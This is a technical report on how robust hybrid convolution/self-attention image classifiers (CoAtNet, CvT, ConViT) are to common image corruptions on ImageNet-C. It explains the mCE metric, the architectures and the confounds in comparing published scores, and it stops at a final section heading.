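# Corruption robustness of networks that combine convolution and self-attention, and where the attention layers should go

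## What are corruption error, convolution, self-attention and hybrid networks?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "fire engine". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and they mainly use two operations to combine information from different parts of the picture. Convolution combines each point with nearby points, using weights that stay the same for every picture. Self-attention can combine each point with every other point, using weights that the network computes separately for each picture. A hybrid network uses both operations, either in different layers or with convolution built into the attention blocks. Corruption robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right label when the picture is noisy, blurred, foggy or badly compressed. This report is about whether the position of the attention layers in a hybrid changes its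 corruption robustness and, if it does, whether any improvement is due to attention itself.

### Measuring robustness to corruption

The standard test comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and damaged them by program. The result, ImageNet-C, has 15 corruption types in four groups:

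- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 types comes at five severities, so every image has 75 corrupted versions. These are common corruptions, meaning that no adversary designs them to fool a particular network. The score is an average over them, whereas adversarial tests measure the worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 types, because the benchmark is meant to test how well a network handles corruptions it wasn't trained on.

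CIFAR-100-C applies the same idea to CIFAR-100, a dataset of 32×32-pixel images in 100 classes, with 10,000 test images. Training on CIFAR-100 takes little compute, which makes it attractive for architecture experiments.

The usual score on ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Let $E_{s,c}$ be the share of images that a network mislabels under corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error for one type is the network's total error divided by that of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012:

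$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad mCE = 100 \times \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} CE_c$$

A lower corruption error is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. Dividing by AlexNet's error accounts for some corruptions being harder than others. For example, fog often hides an object that a change of brightness leaves visible. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline would do.

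This example calculates mCE from two corruption types. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues, 2020) lists AlexNet's average errors as 88.6% under Gaussian noise and 56.5% under brightness changes. A hypothetical network A mislabels 40, 50, 62, 74 and 84% of the noisy images at the five severities. Its average is 62.0%, and 62.0/88.6 gives a corruption error of 70.0%. On the brightness images it mislabels 24, 25, 27, 30 and 35%, an average of 28.2%, and 28.2/56.5 gives a corruption error of 49.9%. The mean of the two corruption errors is an mCE of 59.9. A second hypothetical network, B, is better on noise and worse on brightness.

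| | Noise error (%) | Brightness error (%) | Plain average error (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 62.0 | 28.2 | 45.1 | 54.9 | 59.9 |
| Network B | 53.2 | 35.0 | 44.1 | 55.9 | 61.0 |

Network A has the better mCE, but network B has the higher corruption accuracy, which is the average share of corrupted images that a network labels correctly. Both scores are correct, but they can rank the same pair of networks differently because mCE divides by AlexNet's errors, which makes one point of error on brightness count about 1.6 times as much as one point on noise.

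Papers use different scores and sometimes give them the same name. Hendrycks and Dietterich report an mCE of 76.7 for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers. Multiplying their figure for each corruption type by AlexNet's error on that type, then averaging, gives a plain average error of about 61%, or a corruption accuracy of about 39%. In *Exploring Corruption Robustness*, Morrison, Gilby and colleagues (2021) report an "mCE" of 65.54 for ResNet-50, but they use only severities 2 and 5 and don't divide by AlexNet's error. AlexNet scores 83.18 on their scale instead of 100, and they warn that their values are not directly comparable with published ones.

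Papers also differ in smaller ways. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) mentions that slightly different ImageNet-C pipelines exist, and it takes its AlexNet figures from a later paper than the original benchmark. On CIFAR-100-C, *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) averages the error without dividing by AlexNet's error, while *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) calls such a plain average "Mean Corruption Error". The number of corruption types also varies. *AugMix* uses 15, *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?* (2023) uses 17, and *Puzzle Mix* (2020) uses 19, probably because the benchmark came with four extra types. It is safest to compare numbers within one paper's table, and across papers only when the score, the severities and the list of corruptions all match.

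### Convolution and self-attention

Inside a network, a picture is a grid of positions, and each position $i$ holds a list of numbers $x_i$, one per channel. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *CoAtNet*, write depthwise convolution, the kind that treats each channel separately, as

$$y_i = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{L}(i)} w_{i-j} \odot x_j$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(i)$ is a small window around position $i$, for instance 3×3, and $\odot$ means multiplication channel by channel. The weight $w_{i-j}$ depends only on the offset between positions $i$ and $j$. After training, the network applies the same weights (nine per channel for a 3×3 window) at every position of every picture, clean or noisy.

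Self-attention starts by turning each $x_i$ into three new vectors, a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, by means of three learned matrices. (Dai and colleagues leave these matrices out of their formula for simplicity.) The output is

$$y_i = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{G}} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \in \mathcal{G}} \exp(q_i^\top k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the whole grid and $d$ is the length of a query. The exponential expression is the softmax function. It makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one, so each output is a weighted average of values from across the picture. Training fixes the three matrices, but the weights $a_{ij}$ come from the picture itself.

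When an object in an image shifts, the output of a convolution shifts with it. This property is called translation equivariance, and Dai and colleagues credit it with better generalization when training data is limited. Each output of a convolution depends only on the inputs inside its window, although stacking layers widens the area covered (ten 3×3 layers cover a 21×21 area). A convolution also applies the same weights to every image.

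Self-attention can do both of these things in a single layer, but it is more likely to overfit small datasets, and its computation grows with the square of the number of positions. It also doesn't encode position by itself. The Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and processes them almost entirely with attention. It adds a code for each absolute position, which Dai and colleagues point out breaks translation equivariance.

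Corrupting an image changes the queries and keys, and therefore the attention weights. A network might learn to give damaged regions less weight, or the damage might direct the weights to the wrong places. The formula doesn't determine which happens, so weights that adapt to the image don't necessarily make a network more robust to corruption.

### Blocks, stages and placement

Networks stack these operators in blocks, and a block is one repeated unit of layers. Each block has a token mixer, the part that moves information between positions (here convolution or self-attention), and usually some layers that work on each position separately. Most blocks also have a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output:

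$$y = x + F(x)$$

The input therefore has a direct path around the layer, and the layer only has to learn a correction $F(x)$. This makes deep networks easier to train. It also allows lesion studies, in which researchers delete $F$ from one layer of a trained network, let $x$ pass through unchanged and measure the loss of accuracy. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) found that ViTs tolerate the removal of almost any single layer.

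A stage is a run of blocks at one spatial resolution. Between stages the network downsamples, typically halving the height and width of the grid and increasing the number of channels. For a 224×224 image, a common design has four stages with grids of 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7 positions. The three placements look like this:

```
Stage          1 (56x56)     2 (28x28)     3 (14x14)     4 (7x7)

Late           Conv      --  Conv      --  Attn      --  Attn
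Early          Attn      --  Attn      --  Conv      --  Conv
Alternating    Conv+Attn --  Conv+Attn --  Conv+Attn --  Conv+Attn
```

Late placement uses attention only in the last stage or stages, as in the Conv-Conv-Attn-Attn version drawn here. Early placement puts attention in the first stage or stages. Alternating placement places attention blocks among convolution blocks, in all stages or only some.

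Attention layers are often placed late partly to save computation, which is unrelated to robustness. A 56×56 grid has 3,136 positions, so one layer of full attention must compare about 9.8 million pairs. On a 14×14 grid the number is about 38,000. Dai and colleagues kept their first stages convolutional for this reason. They also required every convolution stage to come before every attention stage, because they assumed that convolution handles local patterns better. Their layouts therefore provide no evidence about early attention. Some networks reduce the computation by limiting attention to a local window, but then the attention is no longer global. Moving attention from stage 3 to stage 1 also changes the size of the grid it works on, so early and late attention always differ in grid size as well as depth.

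### Why a more robust hybrid proves little by itself

If a new hybrid has an mCE ten points below that of ResNet-50, the reason might be attention, but it might also be higher clean accuracy (accuracy on the undamaged test images), a better training recipe, more training data or a larger network. Each of these can produce an effect of about that size or change which network has the lower mCE.

Higher clean accuracy is the most obvious explanation for lower corruption error. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% while mCE fell from 100 to 76.7. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), the earlier version of the benchmark paper, attributes most of the gains in robustness to gains in accuracy. To separate the two, Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error from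 its corruption error before dividing by AlexNet's figure. ResNet-50's relative mCE is 105, so corruption increases its error slightly more than it increases AlexNet's.

Clean accuracy doesn't fully explain corruption error, though, because the training recipe can change it independently. *Puzzle Mix* trained one convolutional network in several ways and tested it on CIFAR-100-C. The version with the lowest clean error, 15.95%, had a corruption error of 42.46%. Training with AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each training image, gave a higher clean error of 20.45% but a much lower corruption error of 32.22%.

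The training recipe can affect corruption error more than the architecture does. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues trained four convolutional architectures with standard augmentation, and their errors on CIFAR-100-C ranged from 53.3% to 59.3%. Training one of them, a ResNeXt, with AugMix instead cut its error from 53.4% to 34.9%. They had removed operations such as contrast and brightness changes from AugMix because these overlap with the test corruptions. A recipe that keeps such operations trains the network on distortions similar to those in the test.

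This makes it hard to interpret Morrison and colleagues' conclusion, from a comparison of twenty pre-trained networks, that vision transformers are inherently more robust than ResNet-50. In their most striking case, DeiT-Tiny, an attention-based network with 5 million parameters, was more robust than a ResNet-50 five times its size, scoring 60.08 against 65.54 on their two-severity measure despite lower clean accuracy. Size and clean accuracy therefore can't explain the difference. But DeiT's designers had also developed a training recipe with heavy augmentation, and comparing downloaded models can't separate the effect of the recipe from that of attention.

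The size of the pre-training dataset can reverse which of two architectures is more robust. Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared ViTs with ResNets after pre-training on datasets of different sizes. With about 1.3 million images, the ViTs were less robust to corruption than ResNets of similar size. With about 12.8 million, most ViTs became more robust, and with 300 million they outperformed the ResNets on most corruptions. A conclusion about attention drawn from only one of these experiments would therefore have depended on the dataset used.

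*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) tested 35 networks and found that mCE falls roughly in line with increases in the number of parameters up to about 100 million, after which the gains become very small. In its table, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 67.98 and the larger ResNet-101 has 56.65, and neither uses attention. This ResNet-50 is almost nine points better than the one from 2019. The architecture has the same name and the clean accuracy is four points higher, so the difference is presumably in the training.

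A fair test of attention therefore compares two networks that differ only in the token mixer of certain stages. They should be nearly equal in size, use roughly the same amount of computation, and share the same training images, pre-training, augmentation, number of epochs and input resolution. Wang and colleagues cite work in which convolutional networks became more robust after adopting the patch-based downsampling of ViTs, so if a hybrid adds both patches and attention, either could explain a change in robustness. Training each network several times with different random seeds would show whether a gap of one or two points is larger than the variation between runs.

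Clean accuracy is hard to control because it results from training, so an experimenter can't set it directly. The best an experimenter can do is report it beside the corruption score, or compare networks that happen to reach the same clean accuracy. Even an identical training recipe isn't fully neutral, since someone usually tuned it for either convolution or self-attention.

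## How do CoAtNet, CvT and ConViT combine the two operators, and how robust are they?

CoAtNet, CvT and ConViT, all from 2021, combine convolution and attention in different ways. CoAtNet uses convolution in its early stages and attention in its late ones. CvT has attention in every stage and adds small convolutions inside each attention layer. ConViT's attention layers behave much like convolutions at the start of training and can then change. The ImageNet-C scores for CvT and ConViT discussed below come from other research groups. No such score for CoAtNet has turned up, though one may exist.

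### CoAtNet: convolution early, attention late

Dai and colleagues wanted attention layers with some of the positional regularity of convolution. They used relative attention, which adds a fixed positional weight to the content score before the softmax. Without the query, key and value matrices, which they again leave out for simplicity, the output at position $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{\exp(x_i^\top x_j + w_{i-j})}{\sum_{k \in \mathcal{G}} \exp(x_i^\top x_k + w_{i-k})}\, x_j$$

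The term $x_i^\top x_j$ measures how similar the content at positions $i$ and $j$ is, so it changes with the image. The term $w_{i-j}$ is one learned number for each offset between positions and, like a convolution's weights, stays the same for every image. On a 14×14 grid, the offsets run from −13 to 13 in each direction, so there are 27 × 27 = 729 of these numbers.

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the positional weight multiplies the content weight. Suppose $w$ is 2 for the position immediately to the left and 0 for a distant one. If both have the same content score, the neighbor receives $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as much weight. If the distant position's content score is 2 higher, the two receive equal weight. The layer can therefore act like a wide convolution or like ordinary attention, depending on which term varies more. If a corruption erased every difference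 in content, only the positional weights would remain and the layer would become a fixed filter. Real corruptions distort the content scores without making them all equal, so we can't predict from the formula how robust the layer will be.

The positional weight has a small effect on clean accuracy. Dai and colleagues' network reached 84.1% on ImageNet with relative attention and 83.8% with standard attention. After pre-training on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of about 13 million images, the figures were 87.9% and 87.4%.

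Dai and colleagues chose the order of the stages separately. A two-layer convolutional stem halves the resolution, and four stages follow on the same grids as in the earlier diagram. Stage 1 is convolutional (C). For the other three, they compared convolution with transformer blocks (T), which contain relative attention. Their rule that convolution must come before attention left four layouts: C-C-C-C, which has no attention, C-C-C-T, C-C-T-T and C-T-T-T. They added a fifth network that cuts the image into patches, as ViT does, and uses relative attention throughout.

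All five had similar numbers of parameters and similar computational cost. Dai and colleagues trained them without augmentation or regularization, for 300 epochs on ImageNet and for 3 epochs on JFT, a private Google collection of more than 300 million images. They used the ImageNet runs to judge generalization, meaning how accurate a network is on held-out images for a given training loss. The JFT runs measured capacity, the ability to fit a very large dataset. The rankings were:

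```
Generalization:  C-C-C-C ≈ C-C-C-T ≥ C-C-T-T > C-T-T-T >> all attention
Capacity:        C-C-T-T ≈ C-T-T-T > all attention > C-C-C-T > C-C-C-C
```

Networks with more convolution generalized better. Capacity was highest with attention in the last two stages, and adding attention to stage 2 did not increase it further. The all-attention network generalized far worse than the others. Dai and colleagues suspect the cause is its coarse patches, which discard fine detail before the first block.

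That left C-C-T-T and C-T-T-T, which had scored 34.40% and 34.36% on JFT. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned the two JFT-trained networks on ImageNet, where C-C-T-T reached 82.39% and C-T-T-T reached 81.78%, though the gap shrank to 0.21 points with 384-pixel images. CoAtNet therefore uses C-C-T-T, which places attention late and also takes less computation.

They also varied how 20 blocks were split between the two middle stages. With 6 convolution blocks in stage 2 and 14 attention blocks in stage 3, CoAtNet-2 reached 84.1% on ImageNet. Accuracy fell to 83.4% with 2 convolution and 18 attention blocks, and was 84.0% with 8 and 12. Some early convolution evidently helps clean accuracy, but the exact amount matters little near the best setting.

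These experiments don't show how the layouts rank in robustness. The held-out images in the generalization test are ordinary photographs like the training images, so a small gap between training and test performance doesn't imply a small loss under noise or blur. The layouts were also trained without augmentation, and augmentation can affect corruption error more than the architecture does.

Replacing a C stage with a T stage changes more than the token mixer. CoAtNet's convolution blocks widen the channels fourfold, apply a 3×3 depthwise convolution and narrow them again. They also contain a squeeze-and-excitation unit, which rescales each channel according to a summary of the whole image, so the convolution stages already have a limited form of global, image-dependent weighting. If C-C-T-T turned out to be more robust than C-C-C-C, attention would be only one of several differences that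 could explain it.

The missing ImageNet-C score for CoAtNet would be hard to measure with publicly available weights. According to the Hugging Face page for *coatnet 0 rw 224.sw in1k*, Google never released the official CoAtNet models. The weights in timm, a widely used library of image classifiers, are reproductions with some changes to the design. A corruption score for one of them would depend on that variant's design and training recipe, so it might not apply to the networks in Dai and colleagues' tables.

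### CvT: convolution inside every attention layer

In *CvT*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) inserted convolutions into the Vision Transformer at two points. They hypothesized that this would improve both accuracy and robustness.

CvT first changes how ViT divides the image. ViT uses patches that don't overlap, typically 16×16 pixels. CvT instead applies a 7×7 convolution that moves 4 pixels at a time, so neighboring patches overlap by 3 pixels. For a 224×224 image, this produces a 56×56 grid. At the start of each of the next two stages, a 3×3 convolution that moves 2 positions at a time reduces the grid, first to 28×28 and then to 14×14. Wu and colleagues call this step convolutional token embedding, where a token is the list of numbers at one grid position.

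The other change is to the queries, keys and values. In ordinary attention, each of these vectors depends on a single position. CvT computes them with a small convolution:

$$x^{q/k/v} = \text{Flatten}\big(\text{Conv2d}(\text{Reshape2D}(x),\, s)\big)$$

The layer arranges the tokens as a grid, applies a depthwise convolution of size $s \times s$ (3×3 in practice), normalizes the result and mixes the channels at each position. It then flattens the grid back into a list and runs attention as usual. Each query, key and value therefore summarizes a 3×3 neighborhood. A filter that averaged its inputs would reduce fine-grained noise before attention compares positions, but the learned filters don't have to be averaging filters.

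The convolutional projections add few weights. In the third stage of CvT-13, which has 384 channels, the 3×3 filters for one projection have 9 × 384 = 3,456 weights, while the channel-mixing matrix has 147,456. CvT also reduces computation by moving the key and value filters 2 positions at a time, which leaves a quarter as many keys. On the 56×56 grid, each layer then compares 3,136 queries with 784 keys, or about 2.5 million pairs instead of 9.8 million. This makes attention practical in the first stage, where CoAtNet does not use it.

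CvT doesn't need absolute positional encodings because its convolutions already carry information about which tokens are neighbors. Wu and colleagues report that removing the encodings didn't reduce accuracy.

CvT uses both attention and convolution at every depth, often within the same layer, so it doesn't fit any of the three placements in the earlier diagram. However, most of the attention in CvT-13 works on the 14×14 grid, because the first stage has only one block and the second has two.

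### ConViT: attention that starts out like convolution

d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, took a less rigid approach. They replaced some attention layers of DeiT with gated positional self-attention (GPSA), which can imitate a convolution but doesn't have to remain one. ConViT otherwise keeps DeiT's structure: 16×16-pixel patches, a single 14×14 grid from start to finish, and 12 blocks. The first 10 blocks use GPSA and the last 2 use plain self-attention.

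An attention layer usually runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. In GPSA, each head $h$ computes one set of weights from content and another from position, then blends them:

$$A^h_{ij} = \big(1-\sigma(\lambda_h)\big)\,\text{softmax}_j\big(q_i^{h\top} k_j^h\big) + \sigma(\lambda_h)\,\text{softmax}_j\big(v_{pos}^{h\top} r_{ij}\big)$$

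The first softmax is ordinary attention. In the second, $r_{ij}$ is a fixed encoding of the offset from position $i$ to position $j$, and $v_{pos}^h$ is a short learned vector that determines which offsets the head attends to. The gate $\sigma(\lambda_h) = 1/(1+e^{-\lambda_h})$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the share of attention that depends on position alone. The weights from each softmax sum to one, so the blended weights do too.

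The convolution-like behavior comes from the starting values. Let $\delta$ be the offset between the two positions and $\Delta$ the offset on which the head should focus. d'Ascoli and colleagues set

$$r = (\|\delta\|^2,\ \delta_1,\ \delta_2), \qquad v_{pos} = -\alpha\,(1,\ -2\Delta_1,\ -2\Delta_2)$$

Multiplying these out gives

$$v_{pos}^\top r = -\alpha\,\|\delta - \Delta\|^2 + \alpha\,\|\Delta\|^2$$

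The last term is the same for every $j$, so it cancels in the softmax. The resulting weight is highest at the chosen offset and falls with the squared distance from it, at a rate set by $\alpha$. Away from the edges of the grid, a head puts about 32% of its positional attention on the target position when $\alpha = 1$ and about 62% when $\alpha = 2$.

A 3×3 convolution combines nine neighboring positions, each with its own weights. Nine GPSA heads can do the same if each focuses on one of the nine offsets, because the layer combines the heads' outputs with learned weights. This is why ConViT-Ti, ConViT-S and ConViT-B have 4, 9 and 16 heads, to match 2×2, 3×3 and 4×4 filters.

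ConViT's gated attention layers only approximate convolutions at the start of training, because d'Ascoli and colleagues initialize every gate at $\lambda = 1$. Since $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, about 73% of the attention initially depends on position and 27% on content. A much higher starting value would have made the layers more like convolutions, but they wanted to keep the gates from getting stuck there.

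ConViT also tested adding the positional and content scores inside a single softmax, as CoAtNet does. With the convolution-like start, this helped in the early epochs but hurt later, because the positional scores were so large that the content scores had little effect. Blending after the softmax avoids this problem. It also limits how much a corrupted image can change the attention weights. While the gate is at 0.73, at most 27% of a head's attention can move. However, this limit changes as training changes the gates, and the values that the head averages still come from the corrupted image.

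In ConViT-S, the average gate falls in every GPSA layer during training. It reaches roughly zero in layers 6 to 10, so the positional term has almost no effect there. In layers 1 to 5, some heads keep a high gate and still use position, while others switch to content. The smaller ConViT-Ti uses position up to layer 4, and the larger ConViT-B up to layer 6.

A related measurement is each layer's average distance between positions, weighted by attention. In plain DeiT, this distance drops in all layers during the first epochs and later grows again in the upper ones. In ConViT, it starts low and grows in every GPSA layer, but stays lower than in DeiT. It grows strongly in the first and final GPSA layers, while the second layer in particular stays local, so the growth doesn't increase steadily with depth.

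ConViT's learned gates broadly match CoAtNet's layout. After training, some heads in the early layers still act like convolutions, while later layers use content-based attention. d'Ascoli and colleagues fixed the last two layers as plain attention in advance, so those layers had no gates to learn. The gates were trained to reduce the loss on clean ImageNet photographs with DeiT's usual augmentation, so they don't show which mixture handles corruption best.

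One ConViT ablation casts doubt on how much of the network's accuracy depends on learned attention. The researchers froze the GPSA layers of ConViT-S+, a 48-million-parameter version, at their convolution-like starting values and trained the rest. Clean accuracy was 78.6%, against 79.1% for a DeiT of the same size with fully trained attention and 82.2% for the complete ConViT. With only 10% of the training images, the frozen network reached 54.3% and DeiT 47.8%. Freezing the layers at random values instead gave much lower accuracy, 73.7% with all the training images and 44.8% with 10% of them. Fixed local mixing can therefore replace learned attention in ten of the twelve blocks and stay within 0.5 points of DeiT's clean accuracy on the full training set, although the complete ConViT still does better.

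### Published corruption errors

The table below compares networks on ImageNet-C. *Deeper Insights into the Robustness of ViTs towards Common Corruptions* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2022) provides the CvT results, as part of a comparison of many transformers using their official weights. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (Mao, Qi and colleagues, 2021) provides the results for ConViT, DeiT and several convolutional networks. All the networks were trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, without pre-training on a larger dataset. The scores are mCE, with errors divided by AlexNet's.

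| Network | Kind | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | Plain transformer | 5.7 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| ConViT-Ti | Hybrid | 5.7 | 73.3 | 68.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 25.6 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| ResNet-50, second version | Convolutional | 25.6 | 79.0 | 65.5 |
| RegNetY-4GF | Convolutional | 20.6 | 79.2 | 68.7 |
| DeiT-S | Plain transformer | 22.1 | 79.9 | 54.6 |
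| ConViT-S | Hybrid | 27.8 | 81.5 | 49.8 |
| CvT-13 | Hybrid | 20.0 | 81.6 | 57.1 |
| CvT-21 | Hybrid | 31.6 | 82.5 | 53.5 |
| DeiT-B | Plain transformer | 86.6 | 82.0 | 48.5 |
| ConViT-B | Hybrid | 86.5 | 82.4 | 46.9 |

Both groups tested DeiT in all three sizes and Swin-T, a transformer that limits attention to local windows. Their mCE values agree to within rounding, with 62.0 and 61.96 for Swin-T. The two groups evidently used the same score, which makes it safer to put their results in one table than is often the case for numbers from different papers.

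ConViT has a lower mCE than DeiT at all three sizes, by 2.7, 4.8 and 1.6 points. The training recipe is unlikely to be the reason, because d'Ascoli and colleagues kept DeiT's settings for these models. Model size may explain some of the largest gap, since ConViT-S has about a quarter more parameters than DeiT-S, but the other two pairs are almost identical in size.

Clean accuracy accounts for nearly all of the improvement. DeiT's three sizes show how mCE falls as clean accuracy rises within one architecture. Going from DeiT-Ti to DeiT-S, mCE drops by about 2.1 for each point of clean accuracy, and from DeiT-S to DeiT-B by about 2.9. These rates give an estimate of the mCE that a DeiT with ConViT's clean accuracy would have:

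| | Clean accuracy (%) | ConViT's mCE | Estimated mCE of a DeiT with that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConViT-Ti | 73.3 | 68.4 | 68.7 |
| ConViT-S | 81.5 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| ConViT-B | 82.4 | 46.9 | 47.3 |

The differences are 0.4 points or less. The estimate is crude, because it joins three single measurements with straight lines and extends the last line slightly beyond DeiT-B. Still, the scores provide no evidence that GPSA makes a network more robust other than by raising its clean accuracy. GPSA appears to give a network the clean accuracy, and with it the corruption error, of a somewhat larger DeiT.

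Even ConViT-Ti's gain in clean accuracy may not come from its convolution-like initialization, because it also has four heads where DeiT-Ti has three. Mao and colleagues trained DeiT-Ti with different numbers of heads at the same total width, and with four heads its clean accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.1%, close to ConViT-Ti's 73.3%. They don't give an mCE for the four-head version in that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 2.7-point difference in mCE is due to the extra head.

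d'Ascoli and colleagues did train pairs with equal numbers of heads and equal width. In the 48-million-parameter pair, ConViT-S+ reached 82.2% clean accuracy and DeiT-S+ reached 79.0%. However, they had lowered the learning rate and the batch size to fit these models on their hardware, and DeiT seems to have suffered from the change. DeiT-S+ scored lower than the smaller DeiT-S, and the largest DeiT in the series reached only 77.5%. Mao and colleagues' table doesn't include these pairs.

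CvT-13, by contrast, has an mCE 2.5 points worse than DeiT-S, although its clean accuracy is almost two points higher and it is slightly smaller. Its plain corruption accuracy is also lower, at 55.3% against 57.2%, so the division by AlexNet's error in mCE doesn't explain the gap. DeiT-S also scores higher on ImageNet-3DCC, a newer benchmark whose corruptions account for a scene's 3D structure, with 57.6% against 56.9%. CvT-21 has a higher clean accuracy than DeiT-B but an mCE five points worse, though it has little more than a third of the parameters.

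These figures are evidence against the idea that mixing convolution into every attention layer automatically makes a transformer more robust, but they don't show that CvT's convolutions do harm. Different groups trained the official CvT and DeiT weights, and differences in training alone can produce a gap of 2.5 points. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned DeiT-S for another 300 epochs without changing its architecture, its mCE fell from 54.6 to 52.2. In a separate test of a noise-based fine-tuning recipe, removing one of the standard augmentations raised DeiT-S's mCE from 48.1 to 52.9. CvT also differs from DeiT in its grid sizes, patches and number of keys in each layer.

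The gap between the convolutional networks and the rest is larger, but it is the hardest in the table to interpret. DeiT-S and the first ResNet-50 are 22 points apart. The second ResNet-50 has the same number of parameters as the first but is 11 points better, presumably because of newer training. Mao and colleagues point out that RandAugment, an augmentation method used to train vision transformers, overlaps with the corruptions in ImageNet-C and may make such comparisons unfair. ConViT and DeiT share a training recipe, so the overlap affects a comparison between them much less than a comparison of either with a ResNet.

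### The conflicting measurements of CvT-21

*Understanding of Feature Representation in Convolutional Neural Networks and Vision Transformer* (Minoura, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2023) reports much worse robustness for CvT than Tian and colleagues found. CvT-21 had an mCE of 98.5, about as bad as AlexNet, and a corruption accuracy of 23.3%, whereas Tian and colleagues measured an mCE of 53.5 and an accuracy of 58.0%. Minoura and colleagues conclude that CvT performs poorly on noisy images.

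Both groups list a clean accuracy of 82.5%, so they appear to have evaluated the same version of the network. Dai and colleagues list 83.3% for the version that takes 384-pixel images. The same network can't have two such different scores on the same benchmark, even though high accuracy on clean images doesn't guarantee high accuracy on corrupted ones.

The list of corruptions doesn't explain the difference. Minoura and colleagues average over the 15 standard types and four extras, but leaving out the extras only moves their CvT-21 figure from 98.5 to 99.4. A general fault in their evaluation doesn't explain it either. For Swin-B, a larger version of the windowed transformer, their results on the 15 standard types average 54.1, within half a point of the values from Mao and colleagues and from Tian and colleagues. Their DeiT-B figure is further from other results, at 52.8 against 48.5, but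 that difference of about 4 points is much smaller than the 45 points for CvT-21.

The pattern of CvT-21's errors across corruption types suggests that something went wrong before the images reached the network. Its corruption error for brightness is 99.8% of AlexNet's. AlexNet mislabels 56.5% of the brightness images on average, so CvT-21 must have mislabeled about 56% of them, compared with 17.5% of clean images. In the same table, Swin-B's error rises from 16.8% on clean images to only about 24% under brightness changes. It would be strange for brightness changes to triple one modern network's error but have so little effect on the others. CvT-21's errors are also high for all 19 corruption types, between 82% and 111% of AlexNet's.

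Incorrect preprocessing could produce this pattern. If an evaluation script rescales pixel values or crops images differently than in training, it damages every image in the same way, and even mild corruptions produce high errors. Minoura and colleagues took some models from timm and others from the model designers' code, so different networks may have needed different preprocessing.

The weights seem to have loaded correctly, because in the same paper CvT-21 scores 7.1% on edge drawings of the ImageNet photographs, the same as the convolutional ResNet-152 and better than DeiT-B's 5.2%. This suggests that the problem is confined to the ImageNet-C run, but that is an inference from the scores and has not been tested. Rerunning the official weights with the preprocessing from CvT's own code would show whether it is correct.

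Tian and colleagues' appendix also contains an error. It gives Swin-B an mCE of 66.70, while their main table gives 54.45. The appendix lists Swin-B's corruption accuracy as 57.5%, and Swin-S, with a similar accuracy of 57.2%, has an mCE of 54.92, so 66.70 is almost certainly a misprint. The CvT rows are consistent by the same check. CvT-21's accuracy and mCE both fall between those of CrossFormer-T and CrossFormer-S. An mCE of about 53.5 is therefore the better estimate for CvT-21, and Minoura and colleagues' figure isn't good evidence that combining convolution with attention makes a network fragile.

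Their results for other networks are still useful. In their table, ResNet-152 has a clean accuracy of 82.3%, and its errors on the 15 standard types average 56.7. CvT-13 has a clean accuracy of 81.6% and an mCE of 57.1. ResNet-152 is much larger than CvT-13, but it nearly closes the gap between ResNet-50 and the hybrids without using attention.

### What the scores can't show about placement

No two networks in the table differ only in where their attention layers are. ConViT has attention in all 12 blocks, and CvT has it in all three stages. ConViT-S is 7.3 mCE points better than CvT-13, but it is also 39% larger, keeps the same grid size throughout and was trained with a different recipe, so this comparison can't show whether placement accounts for any of the gap.

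The closest thing to a placement experiment is a test in which d'Ascoli and colleagues varied how many ConViT layers use GPSA. Accuracy rose with the number of GPSA layers and with how strongly those layers initially focused on nearby positions. But the researchers trained on only 100 ImageNet classes and measured accuracy only on clean images. More GPSA layers also meant more convolution-like layers, so the test can't separate the effect of their position from the effect of their number.

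CoAtNet's layouts would make a better test. Networks of similar size and compute, from C-C-C-C to C-T-T-T, could be trained with the same augmentation and tested on ImageNet-C, with several training runs each to measure the variation. Comparing C-C-C-C with C-C-T-T would estimate the effect of late attention, and comparing C-C-T-T with C-T-T-T would estimate the effect of extending it into stage 2. Either both block types or neither would need squeeze-and-excitation units before a difference in robustness could be attributed to the token mixer.

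## Does attention in the late stages lower corruption error?

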